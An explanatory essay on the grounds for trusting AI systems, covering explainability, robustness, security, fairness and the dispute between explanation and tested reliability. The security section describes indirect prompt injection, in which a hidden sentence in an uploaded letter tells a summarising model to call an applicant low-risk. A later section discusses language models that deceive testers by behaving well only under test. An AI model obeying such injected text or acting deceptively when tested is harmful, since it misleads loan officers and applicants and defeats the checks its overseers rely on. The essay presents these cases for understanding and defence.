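# Explainability, robustness, security and fairness as grounds for trust in AI systems

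## What trust in an AI system means, and the properties said to earn it

Banks, hospitals and welfare offices use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, what a scan shows and which benefit claims to review. Most of these systems are machine-learning models. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the model's internal numbers, called parameters or weights, so that its outputs fit past examples. The resulting model is often too complicated for even its developers to follow. The same is true of language models, the systems behind chatbots.

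People who have to rely on an AI system want reasons to trust it, and researchers repeatedly cite four. Explainability is the degree to which people can find out why a system gave an output or how it works. Robustness is the ability to keep performing when someone deliberately alters the inputs or when the inputs drift away from the training data. Security is the protection of the whole system, including its data, weights and tools, from people who mean to misuse or damage it. Fairness concerns how the system's outcomes and mistakes affect different groups of people.

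Explainability is one of four properties said to earn trust in an AI system, along with robustness, security and fairness. The common advice that a system deserves trust if it can explain itself relies on explainability alone, and it doesn't distinguish between two meanings of "trust".

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on a system for a stated purpose while exposed to harm if it fails. Trustworthiness is the system's actual fitness for that purpose, which does not depend on what anyone believes about it, so people can trust an unfit system or refuse to trust a fit one.

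*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) gives a careful account of how trust in an AI system relates to the properties said to earn it. It starts from a sociological definition in which A trusts B when A believes that B will act in A's interest and A accepts being vulnerable to what B does. Trust therefore requires risk. The paper's example is a model that scores loan applicants. A loan officer who follows the score risks a default, while the applicant risks a refusal or a higher interest rate on a loan she deserves.

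The officer and the applicant trust the same model to do different things. Jacovi and colleagues call this kind of trust contractual, and argue that all trust in AI is of this kind. The "contract" is the specific behaviour a person is counting on, such as "approves people who will repay" or "does not treat applicants differently by race", and it need not be written or legal. On their view, anyone who discusses trust in AI should name the contract. The contract also depends on context, because a model that works well on cases resembling its training data may do badly on unusual ones, even though the task looks the same.

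They give the example of a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, which is no better than chance. If an explanation reveals that its correct answers cluster in one recognisable part of the population, a user can tell when to rely on the model, even though its accuracy has not changed. The broad contract, to be right about everyone, still fails, but a narrower contract covering that group holds.

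On this account, trust in a system is warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that the trust would fall if the trustworthiness fell. Suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring tool because its screens look polished. Polished screens and good models tend to go together, since large budgets produce both. But if someone quietly degraded the model and left the screens alone, the officer would trust the tool just as much. The officer's trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model happens to be excellent. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical case in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

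The definition suggests measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The same test applies to distrust, some of which a good explanation of a bad model should produce. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its trustworthiness justifies, and leave a useful system unused when they trust it too little. The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

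An explanation therefore has to do more than increase people's trust in a system, because a nicer interface can do that too.

### Explainability

A bank might train a model on records of past loans. Each record lists whether the borrower repaid, along with features such as income, existing debts and late payments. The model estimates the probability that a new applicant will repay, and the bank approves everyone above a threshold. Explainability concerns how someone could find out why the bank refused a particular applicant.

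One way to make a model explainable is to build it simple enough to read. An interpretable model might be a small decision tree or a short scoring formula that adds points for a steady income and subtracts points for each late payment. A loan officer can recompute the score on paper and see every factor that went into it. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, stresses that such models provide their own explanations, which match what the model actually computes. She gives no general definition of interpretability, because what counts as readable depends on the field and the reader.

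The other way is to leave the model opaque and add a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to account for the model's output. A model can be opaque because it is too complicated for anyone to understand or because its owner keeps it secret; Rudin counts both as black boxes. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the standard example of a post-hoc method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complex one's behaviour near a single case.

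For a refused applicant the recipe would run roughly as follows. LIME makes a large number of variants of her application, with some of the entries blanked out or changed. It feeds each variant to the bank's model and records the score that comes back. It weights the variants by closeness to her real application, so that near copies count for a lot and distant ones for almost nothing. Then it fits a linear formula to those weighted scores, with a cap on how many features the formula may use. The coefficients are the explanation: the late payment pulled her score down this much, the income pushed it up that much. In symbols, if *f* is the bank's model, *g* the simple formula, *z* a variant and π(*z*) its weight, LIME looks for the *g* that minimises

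Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

subject to the cap. The weight π(*z*) shrinks exponentially with the squared distance between the variant and the original. (Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated the method on text and images, where the variants drop words or grey out patches of a picture.)

An explanation like this, which gives a number for each feature's share in the output, is called a feature attribution. LIME doesn't use the model's internals, so it works on any model, but its formula holds only locally. A feature that decides this applicant's result may matter little across the bank's customers as a whole, and vice versa. Ribeiro and colleagues also concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case being explained, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the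 model's output. An interpretable model has it automatically, but someone has to check it for a post-hoc explanation.

Rudin points out that both kinds of explanation describe the model, not the world. An attribution can show that a late payment lowered the score, but not whether late payments predict default.

### Robustness

The usual way to probe robustness is to look for adversarial examples: inputs that someone has altered slightly and on purpose so that the model gets them wrong. Training uses a loss function *L*, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right answer. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters θ to make the loss small. An attacker does the opposite, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input to make the loss large. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Intersectionality*, gives the standard definition.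 For an input *x* with correct answer *y*, the adversarial example is

*x*† = the *x*′ that maximises *L*(θ; *x*′, *y*), among all *x*′ within distance ε of *x*.

The small number ε limits how much the attacker may alter the input. For photographs, researchers choose it so that a person would not notice the change. For a loan form, it might represent the adjustments an applicant could plausibly make without changing her real ability to repay, such as rounding up her stated income or moving a debt from one card to another.

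*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) defines a measure of robustness for a whole model. It takes the worst loss that any allowed change could cause in each case, then averages those losses over the cases the model will face. A robust model has a low average, and the paper's training method minimises that average directly. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed change can fool the model, which is a stronger result than showing that five particular attacks failed. The result covers only the allowed changes, so a bank that has secured its model against two-per-cent changes in stated income still doesn't know whether applicants could fool it by opening three new accounts.

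A model can also fail without an attacker because of distribution shift, a difference between the data it was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained on loans made in years of low interest rates and full employment will still produce confident scores in a recession, when the link between income and repayment may have weakened. Resistance to adversarial examples does not ensure robustness to distribution shift, because it covers only input changes of up to ε, and a recession can change applicants' data by more than that.

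### Security

An adversarial example attacks a finished model through its input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy for the US standards agency NIST, classifies attacks partly by when they happen and includes several that don't involve slightly altering an input.

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. A dishonest broker might get invented records of repaid loans into the bank's files, and the next version of the model would then favour that broker's kind of client. In model extraction, the attacker works out details of the model's structure or parameters. A rival lender might do this by sending the scoring service a long series of queries and studying the replies. The bank's model may still score well, but those details are no longer secret.

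Language models give attackers another route. Suppose the bank uses one to summarise documents applicants upload. The model receives its instructions and the documents together as text, so a sentence hidden in an employer's letter can work as an instruction, perhaps to describe the applicant as low-risk. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It is distinctive because the attacker is a third party who controls something the system reads, and the person using the system, here the loan officer, is often the one harmed.

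Security also includes protection against ordinary break-ins. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the underlying computers to conventional cybersecurity, but a bank has to defend against those attacks too. Vassilev and colleagues also note that many people use "robustness" to mean the ability to withstand all of these attacks. In the narrower sense, robustness covers only perturbed and drifting inputs.

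### Fairness

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) explain in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that the bank cannot guarantee fairness by withholding race and sex from its model, because other features, taken together, often predict them. Most definitions of fairness are therefore based on the model's results.

The oldest of these measures compares approval rates. The disparate impact ratio is the rate of favourable outcomes in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the advantaged group. If the bank approves 60% of applicants from one group and 42% from another, the ratio is 0.7. The measure comes from US employment law. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) recounts how the Supreme Court, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, stopped a company from selecting workers by intelligence tests and school diplomas that correlated with race,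 although the company's rule never mentioned race. A federal regulation later supplied a threshold of four-fifths, which auditors still use; *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) fails any hiring system with a ratio below 0.80. But under the regulation's text, reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022), agencies will generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact, with allowance for small samples. Feldman and colleagues add that an employer can defend a disparity as a business necessity. A ratio of 0.7 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not establish that the bank discriminated unlawfully.

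Hardt and colleagues prefer a criterion called equalized odds, which requires equal error rates across groups. In lending, for example, the model must approve the same share of each group's applicants who would repay, and the same share of each group's applicants who would default. A weaker version, equal opportunity, requires only the first condition. Cresswell gives another measure, the accuracy gap, which is the largest difference between any two groups in the share of decisions the model gets right.

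These definitions can conflict even with ordinary numbers. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 500 in group B would repay. Three invented models give the following results.

| Model | Approved (A / B) | Disparate impact ratio | Good payers approved (A / B) | Defaulters approved (A / B) | Accuracy (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 800 / 500 | 0.63 | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
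| Equal approvals | 650 / 650 | 1.00 | 81% / 100% | 0% / 30% | 85% / 85% |
| Equal error rates | 780 / 600 | 0.77 | 90% / 90% | 30% / 30% | 86% / 80% |

The model that never makes a mistake fails the four-fifths test badly. Hardt and colleagues raise this as one of their objections to requiring equal approval rates. The model with equal approval rates achieves them by refusing 150 good payers in group A and lending to 150 people in group B who will default, which the accuracy column does not show. The model with equal error rates is less accurate for group B because it misjudges defaulters more often than good payers, and group B contains more defaulters.

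The bank can compute approval rates from its own log, but calculating error rates and accuracy requires knowing who would have repaid, which the bank never learns about the people it refused.

### Where the question came from

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, was a large sponsor of work linking explanation with trust. According to XAITK, the website of a software toolkit for explainable AI, the agency formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), set the goal that users should "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its typical user was an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on an algorithm's recommendation. Early AI systems had reasoned in explicit logical steps and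 could print a trace of them. Newer machine-learning models performed better but could not do this, and DARPA wanted to restore the ability without losing the performance. It proposed to fund both interpretable models and methods that treat a model as a black box, and cited Ribeiro and colleagues as an example of the black-box approach.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes plans to test whether explanations lead users to trust a system appropriately. People would do a task with full explanations, partial ones or none, and with a conventional system for comparison. The evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, performance and understanding of the system, and whether they trusted it when they should.

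Research on security and on fairness began with questions other than whether a system could explain itself. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, traces security research to work on trustworthy computing, beginning with a 1999 National Academies report and continuing through US government research programmes and a 2002 Microsoft memo by Bill Gates. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first poisoning attacks targeted a computer worm detector in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008. Fairness research took its early measures from discrimination law, and Feldman and colleagues saw themselves as introducing the problem of disparate impact to computer scientists. Wing lists all these properties together and calls for research into the trade-offs among them.

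People now tend to take one of three positions on what trust in AI should rest on. Some would base it on explanation, so that people rely on a system when they can see the reasons for its outputs and judge them to be good. Others would base it on tested reliability, meaning a record of correct behaviour on cases like the ones to come, whether or not anyone can explain the outputs. Jacovi and colleagues accept both reasoning and observed behaviour as possible sources of warranted trust. Still others, including Wing and Cresswell, hold that trust needs several separate criteria, because a system whose outputs are well explained can still be fragile, insecure or unfair.

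## The case that trust should rest on explanation

The strong form of the claim that trust should rest on explanation is that an explanation is necessary, so nobody should rely on a system without one, however well it scores in tests. The weak form is that explanations are useful because they add to the evidence from testing. Few people who have worked out the position in detail hold that an explanation is sufficient, although common advice often sounds that way. There is no universal agreement on how much interpretability matters to trust. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, called it "universally agreed" that interpretability is a key element of trust in AI, but *Trust in AI* (2022) denies in its subtitle that interpretability is either necessary or sufficient.

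### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Developers usually judge a model by scoring it on data held back from training. The score misleads them if the training data and the held-back data share the same flaw. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the answer, so a model could score well by using the ID number.

To test whether explanations expose this kind of flaw, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

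The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers, eight of which were right. The two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the researchers showed the same photographs with LIME explanations, which highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the classifier's answer, and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

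Before the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

The experiment had no group that took a second look without explanations, so some of the change may come from repetition. The classifier was also deliberately bad, so anything that made the students more suspicious would have looked like a success. But general suspicion doesn't easily account for the rise from 12 to 25 in the number of students who named the actual flaw.

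In another example from the same paper, the flaw had not been planted. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism got 94.0% right on held-back posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. When Ribeiro and colleagues removed many such features by hand and retrained the model, its score on held-back posts fell to 88.6%. But on a new collection of websites about the two subjects, the cleaned model got 69.0% right and the original only 57.3%, so anyone choosing between them by their scores on held-back posts would have picked the worse model.

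It took a second test, on the websites, to prove the original model worse, and a defender of testing can point to that. But someone has to suspect a flaw before building the test that exposes it, and here the explanations gave reason to suspect one.

The argument so far shows that explanations are useful, which is roughly what Ribeiro and colleagues claim. They offer explanations in addition to accuracy scores and warn against relying on scores alone. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, interprets them as making the stronger claim that interpretability is a prerequisite for trust, and asks what "trust" would then mean. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Requiring interpretability makes more sense when a model can score well without serving the real goal. Lipton's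 example is a model that forecasts crime so that police can decide where to send officers. Its predictions could be accurate and still help to perpetuate the over-policing of some neighbourhoods.

### Models that people can read

Rudin sets a stricter standard than Ribeiro and colleagues do, and she doesn't think post-hoc methods like theirs can meet it. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it would be the model and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user who can't tell which cases those are can't rely on the explanation or the model.

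A simple formula can closely match a model's outputs and still use different information from the model. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a formula can use race to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS does not use it.

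Explanations of image classifiers can leave out too much. Rudin reproduces two maps of the regions that counted when a network classified a picture of a dog, one showing the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. They show which parts of the picture mattered but not how the network used them. (The students could spot the wolf classifier's flaw partly because it was a matter of location: the important patches were snow.)

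Rudin's alternative is to use an interpretable model from the start whenever the stakes are high. Rudin and colleagues write that such models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". For example, a loan officer who reads a scoring formula may find that it penalises something irrelevant and stop using the formula. That distrust would be warranted because a real fault in the model caused it.

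Readable models also make it easier to catch mistakes in how people use them. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately. Many judges may not know this, and a transparent model would let them see it.

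Rudin treats interpretability as almost necessary for high-stakes decisions. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same rule, that black boxes should not be used for such decisions "unless absolutely necessary", and suggests that they probably never are. Rudin and colleagues think that interpretability is probably not needed for advertising, or for outputs that a person can check and correct, such as an outline of the heart's chambers on a scan. They do want it for self-driving cars, even very reliable ones, because people will need to know why a crash happened.

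The rule would have a serious drawback if readable models were less accurate. DARPA's call for proposals included a chart showing accuracy falling as explainability rose. Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data, and calls it a myth that this trade-off is unavoidable.

Some of her evidence again concerns COMPAS. A program called CORELS looks for short lists of if-then rules by minimising

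(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ set at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced a list of three rules. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS. That similarity is a good reason for courts to stop paying for COMPAS, but it is weaker evidence about black boxes in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than with a learning algorithm.

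In 2018 FICO ran a credit-scoring competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicts defaults and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as the explained black boxes, and an interpretable model she had helped build won one of the prizes. Similarly, in her earlier project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team made significant gains by reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

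Rudin expects accurate, readable models to exist in many fields because limited data often allow many different models to be about equally accurate. The larger this collection, which she calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She does not claim that such a model is guaranteed to exist for any given task.

Most of these results, which date from 2018 or earlier, come from tables of meaningful features such as age, income and past arrests. For photographs, Rudin describes networks that identify a bird by comparing parts of it with stored examples, and that are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. Text is harder. Ribeiro and colleagues had already objected that a formula with five to ten features is unsuitable for text, and Rudin's evidence includes no readable substitute for a language model.

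Her legal proposal allows for this. It would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### Reasons that a person can contest

When an automated system turns someone down, she has a different claim to an explanation, because she can't dispute the decision without knowing what it was based on. This claim holds even if the system is accurate.

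The Court of Justice of the European Union took up this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide it. The company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

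The company told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score indicating very good credit standing, the opposite of what the operator had been told. An explanation like that misleads someone who wants to contest a refusal.

A Viennese court that had to enforce CK's rights asked an expert what the company should hand over. He listed the data it had processed, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to CK on each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He added a list of scores that the company had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this. The court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this information EU law required the company to hand over.

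The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how. The complexity of the company's system does not excuse it from this duty. Sending her a formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the company's real assessment differed from the score it sent her, it must also explain the difference.

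The Court ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which the expert's list of scores would presumably have contained. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that a member state may not decide the matter in advance.

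Under the judgment, a person needs an explanation to exercise her rights to express her view and contest the decision. The judgment does not make an explanation evidence that the score is good, or require the kind of model that Rudin wants. Rudin rejects the sort of explanation that the Court thought might be enough, such as telling an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. She argues that the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person, and that such an explanation doesn't help anyone take account of facts outside the database.

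### Trust in reasoning and trust in a record

Jacovi and colleagues call trust in a system's reasoning intrinsic and trust in its observed behaviour extrinsic. Intrinsic trust is like trusting a doctor because she cites respectable studies for her claims, and extrinsic trust is like trusting her because she has a long history of correct diagnoses.

To trust a model's reasoning, a user must understand how the model really reaches its output, and that process must match what the user already believes good reasoning looks like. A layperson may be able to follow every branch of a small decision tree for a task that needs expert knowledge, but if she does not know which factors should matter, reading the tree gives her no grounds for trust. Distrust can also depend on both understanding and prior belief. The students who saw the wolf explanations had grounds for distrust because they could follow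 the explanations and already knew that snow does not make an animal a wolf.

Trust based on a model's behaviour also requires both the model and its evaluation to be trustworthy. For the evaluation, this means that the test cases must resemble the cases in which people will later rely on the model. The newsgroup classifier scored 94.0% on a test that did not meet this requirement.

On this account, an explanation can help people to trust a good system or distrust a bad one, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient to warrant trust. A good record on the right cases can warrant trust by itself, and explaining doesn't guarantee either of the conditions for trust in reasoning.

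Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, set a stricter test. They understand trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, so a doctor who double-checks every output of a diagnostic tool may rely on it but does not fully trust it. Explainability fosters trust in a system, they propose, if and only if

- it supports a justified belief that the system is trustworthy, and
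- because of that belief, the user monitors the system less.

The belief must also depend causally on the system's real trustworthiness, as Jacovi and colleagues require.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explainability is unlikely to pass this test for the system's user. An explanation of an output doesn't measure how reliable the system is, and studying explanations is itself a form of monitoring. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with an AI system about whether a skin lesion is cancerous. The system is more accurate on average than doctors with his experience, so he hesitates to overrule it. He then looks at an explanation, sees that the pixels that most influenced the output lie far from the lesion, and goes with his own judgement. The explanation was valuable because it led him to trust the system less in this case.

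His patient, by contrast, has to trust the doctor and the system together. If explanations help doctors catch the system's errors, the pair becomes more reliable. Ferrario and Loi conclude that explainability may foster the public's trust in the pair even though it does little for the doctor's trust in the system. Explainability can also serve as a rough sign of how reliable the pair is, because nobody has large amounts of test data on each doctor's work with each system.

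One objection is that patients might reasonably trust a system more after learning that its developers had used explanations to debug it. Ferrario and Loi reply that developers can measure the improved system's reliability directly, whatever helped them improve it. That seems right where good tests exist, but it is less reassuring in a case like the newsgroup posts, where the standard test was itself flawed. Their argument for the pair also assumes that people with explanations catch more errors, which only experiments on users can check.

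### Looking inside language models

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei argues that trust in the most capable language models should rest on explanation. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He uses "interpretability" to mean working out, after training, what goes on inside a very large model, rather than building one small enough to read.

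Anthropic's researchers look for "features", combinations of a model's artificial neurons that correspond to a recognisable concept, and "circuits", groups of features that interact to produce an output. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, for example, the researchers can trace how a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with one for "capital" leads to "Austin". They can also turn a feature up or down to check whether it affects the output.

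Amodei argues that developers need to understand a model's inner mechanisms because otherwise they struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. They can block known ways of tricking a model into giving dangerous information, but they find each one only by trying it. Seeing the model's internals might let them block all of these tricks systematically.

Testing is even less reliable if training has produced a model that deceives people, because its good behaviour in a test is then poor evidence of what it will do elsewhere. The wolf classifier didn't behave differently when someone was testing it, so more photographs would have exposed its flaw. Amodei compares talking to a model to find out whether it is deceitful with asking someone whether he is a terrorist. In both cases the answer may tell you something, but you wouldn't rely on it.

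He wants something like a medical scan that reliably finds a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He said the technique was far from this in 2025. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. In one exercise, a team gave a model a flaw and challenged other teams to find it. Several succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the flaw would have stayed hidden without the tools, or that the tools would find a flaw nobody had planted.

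Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Amodei bet that a sophisticated and reliable scan would be possible within five to ten years. He feared that this would be too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he published another long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) presented it as a warning about imminent risks.

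Amodei considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how systems that powerful work, which comes close to calling a view of their internals necessary. He describes interpretability as one of several tools for reducing risk and doesn't call it sufficient. He wants other methods to train the model to behave well and a scan of its internals to check the result. He therefore thinks developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows, since the scan would then stop being an independent check.

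## The case that trust should rest on tested reliability

On the view that trust should rest on tested reliability, an AI system earns trust by performing well in tests and in use, whether or not anyone understands how it works. Jacovi and colleagues call this extrinsic trust.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors have long used treatments they could not explain. They gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have given lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They relied on experience and, later, on clinical trials, which randomly assign patients to a treatment or a comparison and record what happens.

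Plausible explanations have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to try to prevent it, and more of them got cancer and died than in the comparison group.

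Requiring medical AI to be explainable could harm patients if tested but unexplained treatments can be better than explained but untested ones. Suppose an opaque model finds 92 of every 100 tumours in scans and the best readable model finds 87. A hospital that insists on the readable model will miss five more tumours in every 100. The argument holds wherever such a gap exists, though Rudin would reply that these gaps are rarer than people think.

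Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, warn against requiring explainability for models in clinical use, because current explanation methods fail in ways that can cause problems for decisions about individual patients. They instead recommend rigorous validation, both internal (on data from the same source as the training data) and external (on data from elsewhere), as a more direct way to achieve what people hope explanations will achieve. Their objection is to the methods available in 2021, so it does not rule out better ones.

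The comparison with drugs has limits. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new information. How aspirin works is also a fact of nature, whereas people decide how an algorithm works. Because a diagnostic model can change, a trial of it is evidence about the version that the researchers tested, whereas an old aspirin trial is still good evidence about the drug.

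Drug trials also measure what happens to patients. A developer who scores a model on stored scans learns only how often it matches the labels on those scans. So the history of medicine supports trusting an unexplained model that has passed something like a clinical trial much more than it supports trusting one with a good accuracy score.

### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Juan Durán and his co-authors have developed this position into a theory, computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, someone with good eyesight is justified in believing that a bus is coming even if she knows nothing about optics.

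Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, set out the theory for computer simulations. They begin with epistemic opacity. By their definition, a process is opaque to a person if she cannot access and check all the steps that would justify its result. Someone who knows the hardware well enough could justify every step of a program that prints "hello world", but most scientific simulations run through far too many steps for anyone to check. If checking the steps were the only way to justify a result, nobody would be justified in believing the results of these simulations. Durán and Formanek conclude that the justification has to come from outside the simulation, and they name four sources.

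Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the theory to medicine. They imagine a black box called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The four sources, which they call reliability indicators, would apply to it roughly like this:

- Verification compares its answers with solutions that people already know to be correct, and validation compares them with experimental data, such as how patients responded to past doses.
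- Robustness analysis examines whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of some poor simplification. (This is a different sense of "robustness" from resistance to altered inputs.)
- The history of successful and unsuccessful implementations shows how similar methods of design and coding have worked out before.
- Expert knowledge brings in the judgement of oncologists, who can recognise a dose that makes no medical sense.

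The formal claim compares two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | a reliable process) > P(next results trustworthy | earlier results came from an unreliable process by luck)

*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) treats reliability as a propensity to give true outputs in most cases. A track record is evidence of that propensity, but poor evidence if it is short or lucky. Two systems may both have recommended the right dose the last fifty times, but only the reliable one gives doctors good reason to expect that its next fifty will be right too.

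Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot justify trust as reliability does. Suppose a hospital explains its black box with a second program that draws heat maps over the scans. The doctors need a reason to believe that the heat maps describe the black box, but the second program is also too complex to survey, so explaining it would take a third. This is a good argument against relying on post-hoc explanations alone, but it doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program. Durán and Jongsma only ask whether building interpretable models would defeat the purpose of having AI, and the answer depends on how accurate those models are.

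Reliabilism faces a similar regress, since validation is only as good as the test data and the people who run the tests. A reliabilist can answer that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable, whether or not the believer can show it. But justification of this kind doesn't settle whether trust is warranted. If the loan officer trusts a scoring tool because its screens look polished, and the tool happens to be reliable, her beliefs about applicants would be justified but her trust would still be unwarranted. For warranted trust she needs the indicators, because she can check them and some of them would change if the tool got worse.

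### A classifier that labels suspects

High accuracy on a test doesn't make an algorithm reliable in Durán's sense. His example is a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort ID photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". They used more than 1,850 photographs. About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted of crimes or were wanted by the police.

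The network had an AUC of 0.954, which means that if you pick one photograph at random from each group, the network ranks the "criminal" one higher about 95% of the time. Durán reads the figure as 95% of faces classified correctly, which is a slightly different measure. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs rather than just memorising them.

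Durán thinks transparency and computational reliabilism lead to opposite conclusions about Wu and Zhang's network. Under his definition of transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown her the path that led to it and she has reason to believe that this was the path. The network measures features such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and uses these measurements to assign the label. Under transparency, then, someone who has seen this path is justified in believing that the suspect is a criminal. Under computational reliabilism, the belief is not justified, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and the network has no connection with any accepted theory of crime.

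The contrast depends on a rather uncharitable definition of transparency. Most of the students distrusted the wolf classifier after seeing LIME's explanations. Someone who learned that a network labels people as criminals based on the curve of their mouths could come to distrust it too, and Durán concedes in a footnote that a defender of post-hoc explanation could make this argument.

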